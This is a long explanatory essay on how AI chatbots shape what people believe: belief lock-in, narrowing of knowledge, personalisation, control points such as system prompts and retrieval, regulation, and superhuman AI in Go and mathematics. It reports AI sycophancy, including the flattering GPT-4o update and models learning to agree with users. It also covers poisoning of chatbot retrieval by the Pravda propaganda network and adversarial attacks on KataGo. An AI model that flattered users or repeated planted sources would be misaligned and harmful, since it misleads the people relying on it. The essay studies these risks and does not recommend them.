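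The balance of the training data alone can also determine whether the AI system makes learning worse. If both groups rely equally on the system and the majority is twice as large as the minority, the system always makes learning worse once the majority has more than 80% of the training weight. Giving extra weight to the minority can help, but only when segregation is moderate. When the groups mix freely, the extra weight overcorrects, and when they hardly talk, nothing corrects the minority's own errors.

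Acemoglu and colleagues then compare one global AI system with several local ones. Suppose a fishing town knows about fish stocks and a farming town knows about wheat. A local system for each subject learns only from the town with the evidence. The global system has to use the same training weights for both subjects, so giving more weight to one town makes it worse on the other town's subject. Replacing the local systems with the global one must therefore make beliefs worse on at least one subject.

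This result depends heavily on the assumption that the global system uses a single set of weights. A real language model can draw on fishermen's reports for questions about fish and on farmers' reports for questions about wheat. To the extent that it does, it behaves more like a collection of local systems. The theoretical model also makes slow updating look better than it is, because it assumes that the truth never changes and that nobody receives new evidence after the start. In practice, a system that updates slowly may give outdated answers, such as naming a Pope who has died.

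### Narrowing towards the middle

Beliefs can also become less varied even if the average belief isn't distorted. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, starts from the observation that language models tend to give answers near the centre of what they have learned. His example, as The Decoder recounts it, is the question of what causes inflation. The answer "monetary policy" isn't made up, but someone who learns only that answer will miss the other explanations.

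In his model, the truth is a distribution of knowledge, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge*, which reproduces part of his text, explains that the public forms its picture of this distribution from the 100 most recent contributions. People decide whether to look for new knowledge based on what they personally gain from it, and those who do also share what they find with the public. AI makes the middle easier to reach. If fewer people then make the effort to explore the tails, rare ideas disappear from the 100 contributions, and the public picture becomes narrower than the truth.

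How much the range of ideas people see narrows depends on how much the AI system leaves out. If knowledge follows a bell curve and people see only ideas within one standard deviation of the centre, they miss about a third of the ideas, and the spread of what they see is 54% of the true spread. The average is unchanged, so testing for the most widely accepted answer would not reveal the loss.

People could stop this narrowing by valuing rare knowledge enough to look for it. But they would first have to know it existed, and the narrowing may also make them think there is less to find. Druck and Smith point out that journalists can cause narrowing without AI if they all read Google's top results.

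### When everyone becomes confident and wrong

The narrowing in Peterson's model leaves the central answer alone. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe how a community could become permanently attached to a false answer. In their model, people keep gathering evidence of their own and also consult an AI system, which learns from what they believe. The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice:

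1. A person tells the AI system what she believes, or it learns this from her messages.
2. The system combines her belief with everyone else's and gives her the result.
3. She treats the answer as independent evidence, though it partly repeats her own opinion, and becomes more confident.
4. The system learns from her greater confidence, and the cycle repeats.

Let λ<sub>1</sub> be how much the system trusts each person and λ<sub>2</sub> how much each person trusts the system, where 1 means trusting the other's stated belief as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 people and one AI system, beliefs fail to reach the truth if

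(*N* − 1) λ<sub>1</sub> λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

With 100 people, both kinds of trust need only exceed 0.1 to cross the threshold. Below it, people's own evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth, but above it, early chance errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four controversial subjects. Each repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model whose only information was the group's own opinions. On all four subjects, opinions that started spread out ended close together near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and a language model playing a person may change its opinion more easily than a person would.

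For evidence about real people, the researchers examined conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. Over a year, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Variety also tended to start falling when a new version of a model arrived. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. People may also have changed what they used the chatbot for, which would alter their messages without altering their beliefs.

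A community can escape lock-in if some of its members test the answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises research by Collins and colleagues in which simulated people can learn for themselves or copy an AI system that follows the population's average. Copying takes less effort, but a population of copiers fails to notice when the world changes, so being able to copy leaves the population no better off in the end, a puzzle known as Rogers' paradox. The simulated population does better when people who have copied a bad answer can discard it and learn for themselves.

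### Personalised answers and flattery

In all these models, everybody consults the same system and it treats them alike. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues instead that systems will create content for each individual and so break up people's shared picture of reality. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* similarly argues that people may hear only the beliefs of their own group and come to think that every group has its own truth. Both describe how division could happen but don't measure whether it is happening.

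Experience with social media may not be a reliable guide to the effects of AI answers. Recommendation systems choose posts for each user individually, whereas Qiu and colleagues note that developers have mostly trained language models to satisfy all their users at once. Reviews of the research also have not reached a firm conclusion about recommendation systems and echo chambers.

A chatbot can still adapt to a user within a conversation. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people may rate an answer higher if it agrees with them. A model can therefore learn to agree with users' opinions even if nobody intended it.

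Flattery would divide people if chatbots answered them with stronger versions of their own views. Suppose two users place themselves at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale about a policy, and each asks a chatbot and moves halfway towards its answer. Let *k* be how strongly the answer follows the user's own view. At *k* = 0, both users hear the same answer, 50, and move closer together. At *k* = 1, each hears their own opinion repeated and doesn't move. Above 1, each hears a stronger version of it, and the two move further apart.

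| How far the answer follows the user (*k*) | Answers they hear | Views afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 40 and 60 |
| 0.5 | 40 and 60 | 35 and 65 |
| 1 | 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 |
| 1.5 | 20 and 80 | 25 and 75 |

A chatbot whose answers lean only partly towards each user's views still brings users' beliefs closer together. One that repeats each user's views leaves their beliefs as far apart as before, though each user may become more confident and so harder to persuade later. To drive users further apart, a chatbot has to go beyond their existing views, perhaps by giving them new arguments for their side.

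In 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues, AI search summaries moved attitudes towards whichever side they stressed. If a search engine showed half the population a health measure's benefits and the other half its harms, effects of that size would leave the two halves about half a standard deviation apart. But if every voter talked to a chatbot that supported the other side's candidate, as in the 2025 election experiments of Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, the two camps would move closer together.

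An AI system that personalises its answers can give people different arguments for the same conclusion, or different conclusions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation adds little to persuasion. This is reassuring about tailored arguments, but we can infer little from it about a system that tells each side of a dispute that it is right.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would merely replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that the small ones are harder to create. With one person and her own AI system, *N* − 1 is 1, so the product of the two kinds of trust must exceed 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. This condition is hard to meet with today's chatbots, but if a machine plainly surpassed every expert, it would be natural for a user to trust it more than herself. If the machine also repeated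 her own opinions back to her, she would have no reason to suspect it.

### Choosing a system and choosing a language

People could also divide themselves by picking the chatbot that agrees with them, much as they pick newspapers. Competing models learned from similar text and make many of the same mistakes, which limits how far this would go by accident. A company that wanted its system to have a distinct political outlook would have to create that outlook deliberately. If several companies did so, the beliefs of each system's users could grow more alike and further from everyone else's.

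Some differences in AI answers arise even when users haven't chosen a particular outlook. When Lin and Blachez tested chatbots, for example, the chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English. Two neighbours who use the same product in different languages may therefore receive different accounts of the same event. If each shows the answer to friends who speak the same language, those friends will mostly agree with it, and the neighbours may not learn that the other account exists.

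### Private answers and public ones

Even if a chatbot gives everyone the same true answer, its users may not know that others have received it, as viewers of a television broadcast do. Michael Chwe, whose models of revolt showed why people need to know what others know, argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies and widely watched broadcasts matter partly because each member of the audience knows that the others are watching. This helps explain why companies pay so much to advertise during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Someone considering a new kind of computer, for example, wants to know that other people will buy it too, since otherwise there will be little software for it.

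People who get the same answer privately from an AI may not know that others share their belief. Suppose a bank is sound but would fail if a third of its customers withdrew their money on the same day. A rumour spreads, and every customer privately asks a chatbot whether the bank is sound. The chatbot correctly tells them all that it is, so they now share a true belief. But a customer who does not know what the others have heard may still expect them to panic. If she does, she has good reason to withdraw her money first.

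If the central bank's governor says on the evening news that a bank is sound, its customers learn that it is sound and that other customers have heard so. A chatbot that said the same could have this effect only if everyone knew that everyone else had asked it and received the same answer. Personalisation would make that harder, even if it never changed the substance of answers about banks, because a customer who knows that answers vary cannot infer what her neighbour was told. Random variation, such as the day-to-day changes Full Fact found in chatbots' answers, makes this harder too.

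As people move from broadcasts to private conversations with machines, members of a community could therefore agree on more things but be less aware that they agree. Losing that awareness would matter most where people need to act together, as in a bank run, a boycott or a vaccination campaign. It matters much less for Maria's choice to drink grapefruit juice, because her decision does not depend on anyone else's.

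### Chatbots as public fact-checkers

People can also ask a chatbot in public. On the social network X, a user can reply to a post by tagging Grok, the network's chatbot, and asking whether the post is true. The answer appears below the post, so people who read it know that others can see it too. This restores some of the shared knowledge that a broadcast creates, but only among people who follow that conversation.

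These questions are hard for a chatbot because a disputed post often contains the falsehood that someone wants checked, and the question may repeat it. Chatbots did much worse on news questions when Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail. That test used private multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of public fact-checks, but it suggests that accuracy on ordinary news questions is a poor predictor of accuracy on misleading ones.

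A public answer may also be less persuasive than a private one. The AI system that weakened conspiracy beliefs in the research by Costello and colleagues addressed each person's own reasons for believing. A reply under a post can address the reasons of the person who asked, but thousands of readers may believe the post for other reasons.

If a chatbot tells someone something false in private, nobody else is there to object. When it replies publicly under a post, a pharmacist who happens to read the answer can correct it, and everyone who reads on will see the correction. But until somebody does, a wrong answer looks settled to the whole audience. Readers who distrust the chatbot's owner may also reject a correct answer, and then argue about the chatbot as well as the original question.

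### When each tendency wins

In the two-user calculation, a chatbot moves the users' beliefs closer together when *k* is below 1 and further apart when it is above 1. Convergence is therefore more likely on questions where systems give everybody the same answer, such as the date of an election or the cause of a disease. Division is more likely where a system has learned to agree with its users, or where rival systems give opposing answers and their users seldom talk to each other. Both can happen in the same community. People who argue about immigration using different chatbots may still believe the same wrong figure for last year's arrivals, because both chatbots retrieved it from the same page.

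Greater reliance on machines speeds up these changes but doesn't alter their direction. If the two users moved 90% of the way to the chatbot's answer instead of half, a shared answer would bring them from 30 and 70 to 48 and 52 in one step. With *k* at 1.5, they would move to 21 and 79. People would have good reason to rely more on machines that surpassed human experts, so small differences in how those machines treated their users would have larger effects.

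Convergence is good when the shared answer is true, as when most people agree that smoking causes lung cancer. But someone who cannot check an answer cannot tell whether ten systems agree because they are all right or because they have all made the same mistake. People can distinguish the two cases using evidence from outside the systems, such as a new measurement or a failed forecast, but only if someone is still looking for it.

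## Who decides what AI systems tell people

Chatbots can share a mistake by accident, but a company, a government or an advertiser may also want people to hear a particular answer. Somebody can shape an AI system's answers at five points.

| Point of control | Who decides | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, within limits its government sets | Very little, unless the developer publishes the data |
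| Further training | The developer, and the people who rate answers for it | A change in the answers, but not the reason for it |
| Standing instructions | The company that runs the chatbot, which may not have built the model | A change in the answers, and the wording if the company publishes it |
| Retrieved sources | The company that runs the search, and anyone who writes pages to suit it | Which pages the system cites, but not why it chose them |
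| Payment | The company and its advertisers or publishing partners | A labelled advertisement, but not an effect on the answer itself |

### Training data and further training

China has the best-documented controls on training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a standard from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires developers to check each source of text before collecting it. They must reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes political offences. The standard also bars them from training on information that the authorities have blocked.

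A model trained this way does not have to refuse questions or withhold information, because its training data may never have included the blocked account. Its user sees an ordinary, fluent answer. An outsider could compare the answer with a foreign model's, but a difference might also come from how much Chinese text each model was trained on.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they use in further training, so outsiders can read how the companies want their models to behave but cannot tell from the documents whether the training worked.

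Training can also produce results that the developer did not intend. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped make the model more flattering.

People noticed the flattery because it was so common. Peter, Simperl and Devlin found that further training made models mention renewable energy more and alternative economic systems less, but they could measure this change only because they had versions of the models from before and after the training. Companies that sell access to a finished model rarely offer the earlier version for comparison.

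### Instructions that change overnight

A chatbot's operator usually places standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and users don't normally see them. Training a model takes weeks or months, but an employee can rewrite the system prompt in minutes and so change the answers everybody gets.

In May 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about a player's statistics and got a reply that brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*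 (2025). If xAI's account is right, one person with access could change what Grok told people without the company's approval.

The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for biased answers in February. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, so outsiders could see that in July the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

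*The New York Times* later asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its instructions. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left. An owner can therefore quickly move some of a system's answers toward a particular outlook, but others may move away from it.

The May change was easy to spot because it showed up in conversations about baseball. A narrower instruction would be much harder to find. If an operator slanted one answer in 200, a tester who asked 100 random questions would have about a 61% chance of seeing no slanted answers. Publishing the prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use, and outsiders have to trust the company on that.

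### Retrieved sources

When an AI system looks up documents, its search process determines which pages it can use. Changing that process can affect millions of answers without any change to the model. Limy, a marketing company that tracks AI citations, found that Wikipedia's share of those citations fell from 1.46% to 0.22% over 12 months, mostly in a single step between March and April 2026. Wikipedia's articles can't have become that much less useful in a month, so a change in one or more companies' retrieval is a likelier cause. However, Limy's data come from its customers' accounts, and a change in the mix of questions could also have contributed.

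Anyone who publishes online can also try to influence what AI systems retrieve. Musk's xAI did so on a large scale in October 2025 by launching Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its AI system writes. Researchers compared it with nearly 18,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that many articles closely resembled Wikipedia's, but a substantial subset differed in style, sourcing and political lean. The comparison does not show which encyclopedia is more accurate.

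Grokipedia can influence people who never visit it, because rival companies' AI systems have begun to cite it. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, relaying a report by The Verge, lists products from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity as well as ChatGPT. These citations were still rare in early 2026. According to Storyboard18, the marketing firm Profound put Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. But people who avoid Grok because they distrust Musk may still get answers that draw on his encyclopedia.

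### Propaganda written for machines

Governments can try the same thing in secret. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Its researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

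Two tests in the spring of 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether it works. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 34% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real response in the rest (infoDOCKET, 2025).

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, sent 13 prompts from Britain and Switzerland to four chatbots, repeating each prompt to allow for random variation. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers, or 1%, used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

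They attribute the remaining cases to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from very specific prompts, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. They argue that if grooming worked, the citations would have appeared in answers to all types of prompt.

That argument is weaker than their figures. A propagandist has good reason to write about subjects nobody else covers, because a page with few competitors is more likely to reach readers, as the supplement shop's page on grapefruit juice did. Grooming and data voids can therefore be two parts of one process, and the researchers accept that people sometimes create data voids on purpose. Their low rates are still good evidence that flooding the web has little effect on chatbots' answers about well-covered subjects. The test used only 13 prompts, all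 in English, so it doesn't show how well chatbots do in languages with fewer reliable sources.

Outsiders can detect this kind of influence more easily than a slanted training set, because they can count the links. But users can't always tell from a citation that the source is unreliable. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim presented the sites as part of "conflicting reports".

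### Payment

Some AI companies pay publishers for their content. In December 2023 OpenAI and the German group Axel Springer agreed that ChatGPT would summarise articles from the group's publications, including some that readers normally have to pay for. Such deals could favour large publishers, because a small newspaper has less to sell and a publisher that blocks AI companies' crawlers leaves them with only its rivals' version of events. The effect on citations is less clear. In March 2025 the Tow Center at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools and found that a licensing deal did not guarantee that a tool would identify a partner's articles correctly.

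Advertising gives a company a reason to care which products its chatbot recommends. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, exclude them from conversations about health or politics, and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. Anyone can check the labels, but checking for influence would require comparing answers with and without a given advertiser while everything else stayed the same. Before Google came to rely on advertising, its founders warned in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers.

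Companies can also pay to influence answers without dealing with an AI developer. *How Large Language Models Source Brand Reputation Across Languages and Markets* (Zatuchin, 2026) starts from the observation that the web sources a model retrieves determine what it says about a company. Firms such as Ahrefs sell access to databases of AI prompts and answers, so clients can see where they appear and who appears instead. These databases are now among the best evidence of what chatbots cite, but the firms that hold them earn money from people who want to change those citations.

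### Measuring political lean

Many researchers have tested whether these choices together give models a political slant. David Rozado reported in *PLOS ONE* in 2024 that most of 24 conversational models scored left of centre on 11 political questionnaires. Models that had not gone through further training scored close to the centre, which might suggest that the slant comes from that training. But these models' answers were often incoherent, and a model that answers at random will also score near the centre.

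The same year, Röttger and colleagues objected that questionnaires force a model to choose from a fixed list. When they let models answer freely, or changed the wording used to force a choice, the answers changed. A chatbot's questionnaire score may therefore be a poor guide to what it tells someone who asks for help understanding a tax proposal.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge models' written answers to 30 political questions. Respondents saw most of the 24 models as leaning left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. This method is closer to normal use, but it measures perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to people whose party dislikes the facts.

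Developers run their own tests of political even-handedness. In November 2025 Anthropic gave models matching requests from opposite political sides and checked whether they put equal effort into both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89%. A Claude model did the main grading, which is an obvious weakness, although it did not give a Claude model the highest score.

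These disputes stem from disagreement about what makes an answer neutral. Neutrality could mean taking the midpoint between the parties, treating both sides equally, or following the best available evidence. These standards give similar results on abortion policy, where values drive much of the disagreement, but not on whether human activity is warming the climate, where a chatbot that took the midpoint would be wrong.

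### What governments require

The United States has adopted two of these standards for the language models that federal agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025 requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, puts the order into practice. Sellers must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report violations, and agencies may ask for more, such as system prompts and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memo does not govern what chatbots tell the public, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

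Federal agencies have been writing these rules into their purchasing requirements in 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its instructions in May, and the Pentagon followed on 20 October with template contract language (Harper, 2026). Contractors will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an AI system's answer may have broken the rules (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

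The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a stricter contract clause in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause would forbid contractors to intentionally introduce partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved references or system prompts. That list covers every point of control in the table above except payment. Contractors who identified a change that materially increased bias would have to report it within seven days. The government could also run its own bias tests without revealing the questions, which would prevent developers from training for the test but also from checking whether it was fair.

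Two features make the order's neutrality less strict than it sounds. It allows partisan judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, so a company could apparently sell an openly partisan system. The only "ideological dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which opponents of that cause associate with the left. The budget office's memo omits that example, but officials will still have to decide which answers count as dogma.

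China regulates what AI services tell the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a safety assessment and register, and the services' answers must respect "core socialist values". These rules date from August 2023 and were still in force in November 2026. That month, ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reported 1,245 registered services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave a total of 748 for the end of 2025. Scientific American reported that the regulator's draft rules applied the same values to chatbots and agents that imitate people.

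The TC260 standard also requires providers to screen what users type in every conversation, to guide the model towards "positive" content, and to retrain the model when monitoring finds a problem. Providers must also make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is a sensible demand for accuracy on most questions, but it makes existing common belief part of the test of a good answer, so a system that discovered a widespread mistake could fail the test by correcting it.

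### Broadcasters, search engines and chatbots

A few companies have previously controlled much of what people learned. In the United States, three television networks drew about 90% of the prime-time audience in the 1970s. A federal court found in 2024 that Google handled almost 90% of American web searches.

| Source | Main suppliers | Share of use | Ease of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| US television, 1970s | Three networks | About 90% between them | Turn a dial |
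| US web search, 2020 | Google | Almost 90% | Free, but many people keep the default |
| Chatbots, 2025–26 | A handful of large developers | No comparable figure | Free, but a new chatbot lacks the user's history |

One way to compare such markets is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared market shares, which gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For three television networks with 30% each and one other supplier with 10%, the number is about 3.6. For a search engine with 90% and one rival with 10%, it is about 1.2. If one chatbot had 60% of use and four others had 10% each, it would be 2.5, between television and search.

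Nobody can do this calculation reliably for real chatbots from the figures companies announce. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google claimed 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. Many people use both, and the companies count over different periods. Google's position is also stronger than the app's user count indicates, because Google shows AI summaries to people who only meant to search.

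Fewer companies decide what AI systems tell people than the number of products suggests. Besides its 1,245 registered services, China had 955 registered applications that run on models somebody else had registered. The applications' owners can write their own system prompts but inherit the models' training.

Defaults strongly influence what people use, even though switching is easy in every row of the table. The court found that Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which would have made little sense if most people compared the alternatives. Television had another safeguard that private conversations lack, because a critic in the 1970s could watch the same bulletin as everyone else and complain about it the next morning.

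### Whether competition and open models limit control

Because AI companies compete, someone who doubts an answer from Grok can ask Claude or Gemini in a few seconds. Companies also gain if a rival's slant becomes a scandal.

Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a stronger check. If a library runs its own copy, no company can change that copy overnight, and the library can retrain it. In February 2025, the company Perplexity released a version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that it had trained to answer political questions the original avoided. This removed some of the Chinese government's influence on the answers, but Perplexity's staff then decided what the better answers were.

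Similar training weakens both checks. If every company's model has learned the same mistake or leaves out the same unpopular proposal, a user who switches will see the mistake confirmed or the proposal still missing. Competition can also make models more alike, because it gives every company a reason to build a model that flatters users, as OpenAI did by accident in 2025.

Competition therefore works best against a slant that belongs to one owner, because users can compare that owner's system with others, and poorly against a slant that all the suppliers share. Even with a single owner's slant, users have to notice it before they will leave because of it, and few people ask two chatbots the same question. Regular published tests by independent groups would expose a slant better than the occasional suspicious user can.

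The strongest open models are also becoming harder to run and may become harder to get. A model with two trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even at half a byte per parameter, far more than a home computer has. Many leading open models are Chinese, and on 16 October 2026 China proposed new controls on exporting them. Models of that size would need a licence, as would those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations or ranked in a leaderboard's top ten, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The proposal includes "automatic" licences, so it may be mostly paperwork. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies already have to register such exports while the government considers the draft.

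In China, a provider that builds a public service on someone else's model must use one filed with the authorities, so using an open model from abroad does little to avoid state control. Elsewhere, a library with its own model would still need a way to look up recent events. Few organisations maintain an index of the whole web, so the library would probably have to pay a search company for access to one, and that company's ranking would determine which pages the model read.

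## What happens to human authority where machines know more

A tester can show that a chatbot is wrong or slanted by comparing its answers with those of human experts. That method fails once the machine is better than the experts. Chess and Go programs passed that point years ago, AI systems passed it in parts of mathematics in 2026, and they are close to it in forecasting. Human experts have lost less authority in some of these fields than in others.

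### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In both games, players now treat programs as the authority on the best move. When two grandmasters disagree about a position, they check it with a chess program, and online tournament viewers see the program's evaluation beside the board. Databases settle disputes about chess positions with seven pieces or fewer by giving the result of perfect play.

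*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. The study examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. After such programs appeared, players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and those new moves were better than new moves had been in the past.

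A program did the grading, so a player who memorised the openings it rated highest would have scored better without understanding them. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that professionals improved most early in the game, where memorising helps most. But early moves are also the hardest to judge, so players had the most to learn there.

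Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested understanding more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched its internal calculations for strategic ideas rare in human play and kept only those that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. With only four players, the study can't rule out that practice alone helped, and the grandmasters never saw the ideas that the other program had failed to learn. People can probably learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered, but nobody knows how much.

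A superhuman program can also have a weakness that a person can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to beat KataGo by surrounding a large ring of KataGo's stones, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program. The rules of Go determine the winner, so nobody could argue that the program had been right.

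Human players have kept their audience. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying he could not beat the machines even if he became the best player in the world. But the website Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after Kasparov's defeat. Most members want to play against people or watch people compete, and those who want to know the best move use a program.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

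In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal version of its model Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices. Each result came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an unreleased model produced them from about 4,000 problems, and that about half were unverified at release. One claimed result is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

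About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). *What the Machine Invented* (2026) classified 38 of the families and labelled the main result as formalised (written out in Lean) in 19 of them. In five others, Lean covers only companion results. In one of those five, the Lean code covers supporting steps from four of the family's nine manuscripts. The classification records which files exist, but not all of them were run.

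Results without Lean proofs depend on someone reading them to check for errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if somebody had formalised it. Liu counts another fourteen manuscripts that OpenAI revised within days.

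Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The failures affect how far to trust the successes. If 1% of the 4,000 attempts ended in a false proof that nobody at the company noticed, there would be 40 false proofs, enough to spoil more than a tenth of the 372 families.

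### What a machine-checked proof settles

Some machine discoveries are easy for people to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. The conjecture implies that formulas of a certain kind never turn two different sets of numbers into the same set. The counterexample is an explicit set of formulas, so anyone with the right training can check the calculation. According to Liu, other people verified it within a day using a proof assistant similar to Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao also explained it.

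On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines. He told reporters that the full proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. At 20 pages a day, it would take 34 years to read.

The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. According to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, mathematicians at that point could give public grounds for accepting the theorem, but they could not yet explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter or where else those ideas might lead.

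*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians trust a proof that passes Lean's check at least as much as one that has passed the most severe peer review, provided the code states the intended theorem. People still have to check that it does, but they need to read only the definitions and the theorem statement, which are a tiny fraction of the code.

People also have to check that the code matches any accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. On 6 October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of the written proof did not match the Lean version. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, readers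 who studied the paper to learn why the theorem is true were studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it still requires humans to accept the proof. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass before the institute considers a prize.

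### How mathematicians have responded

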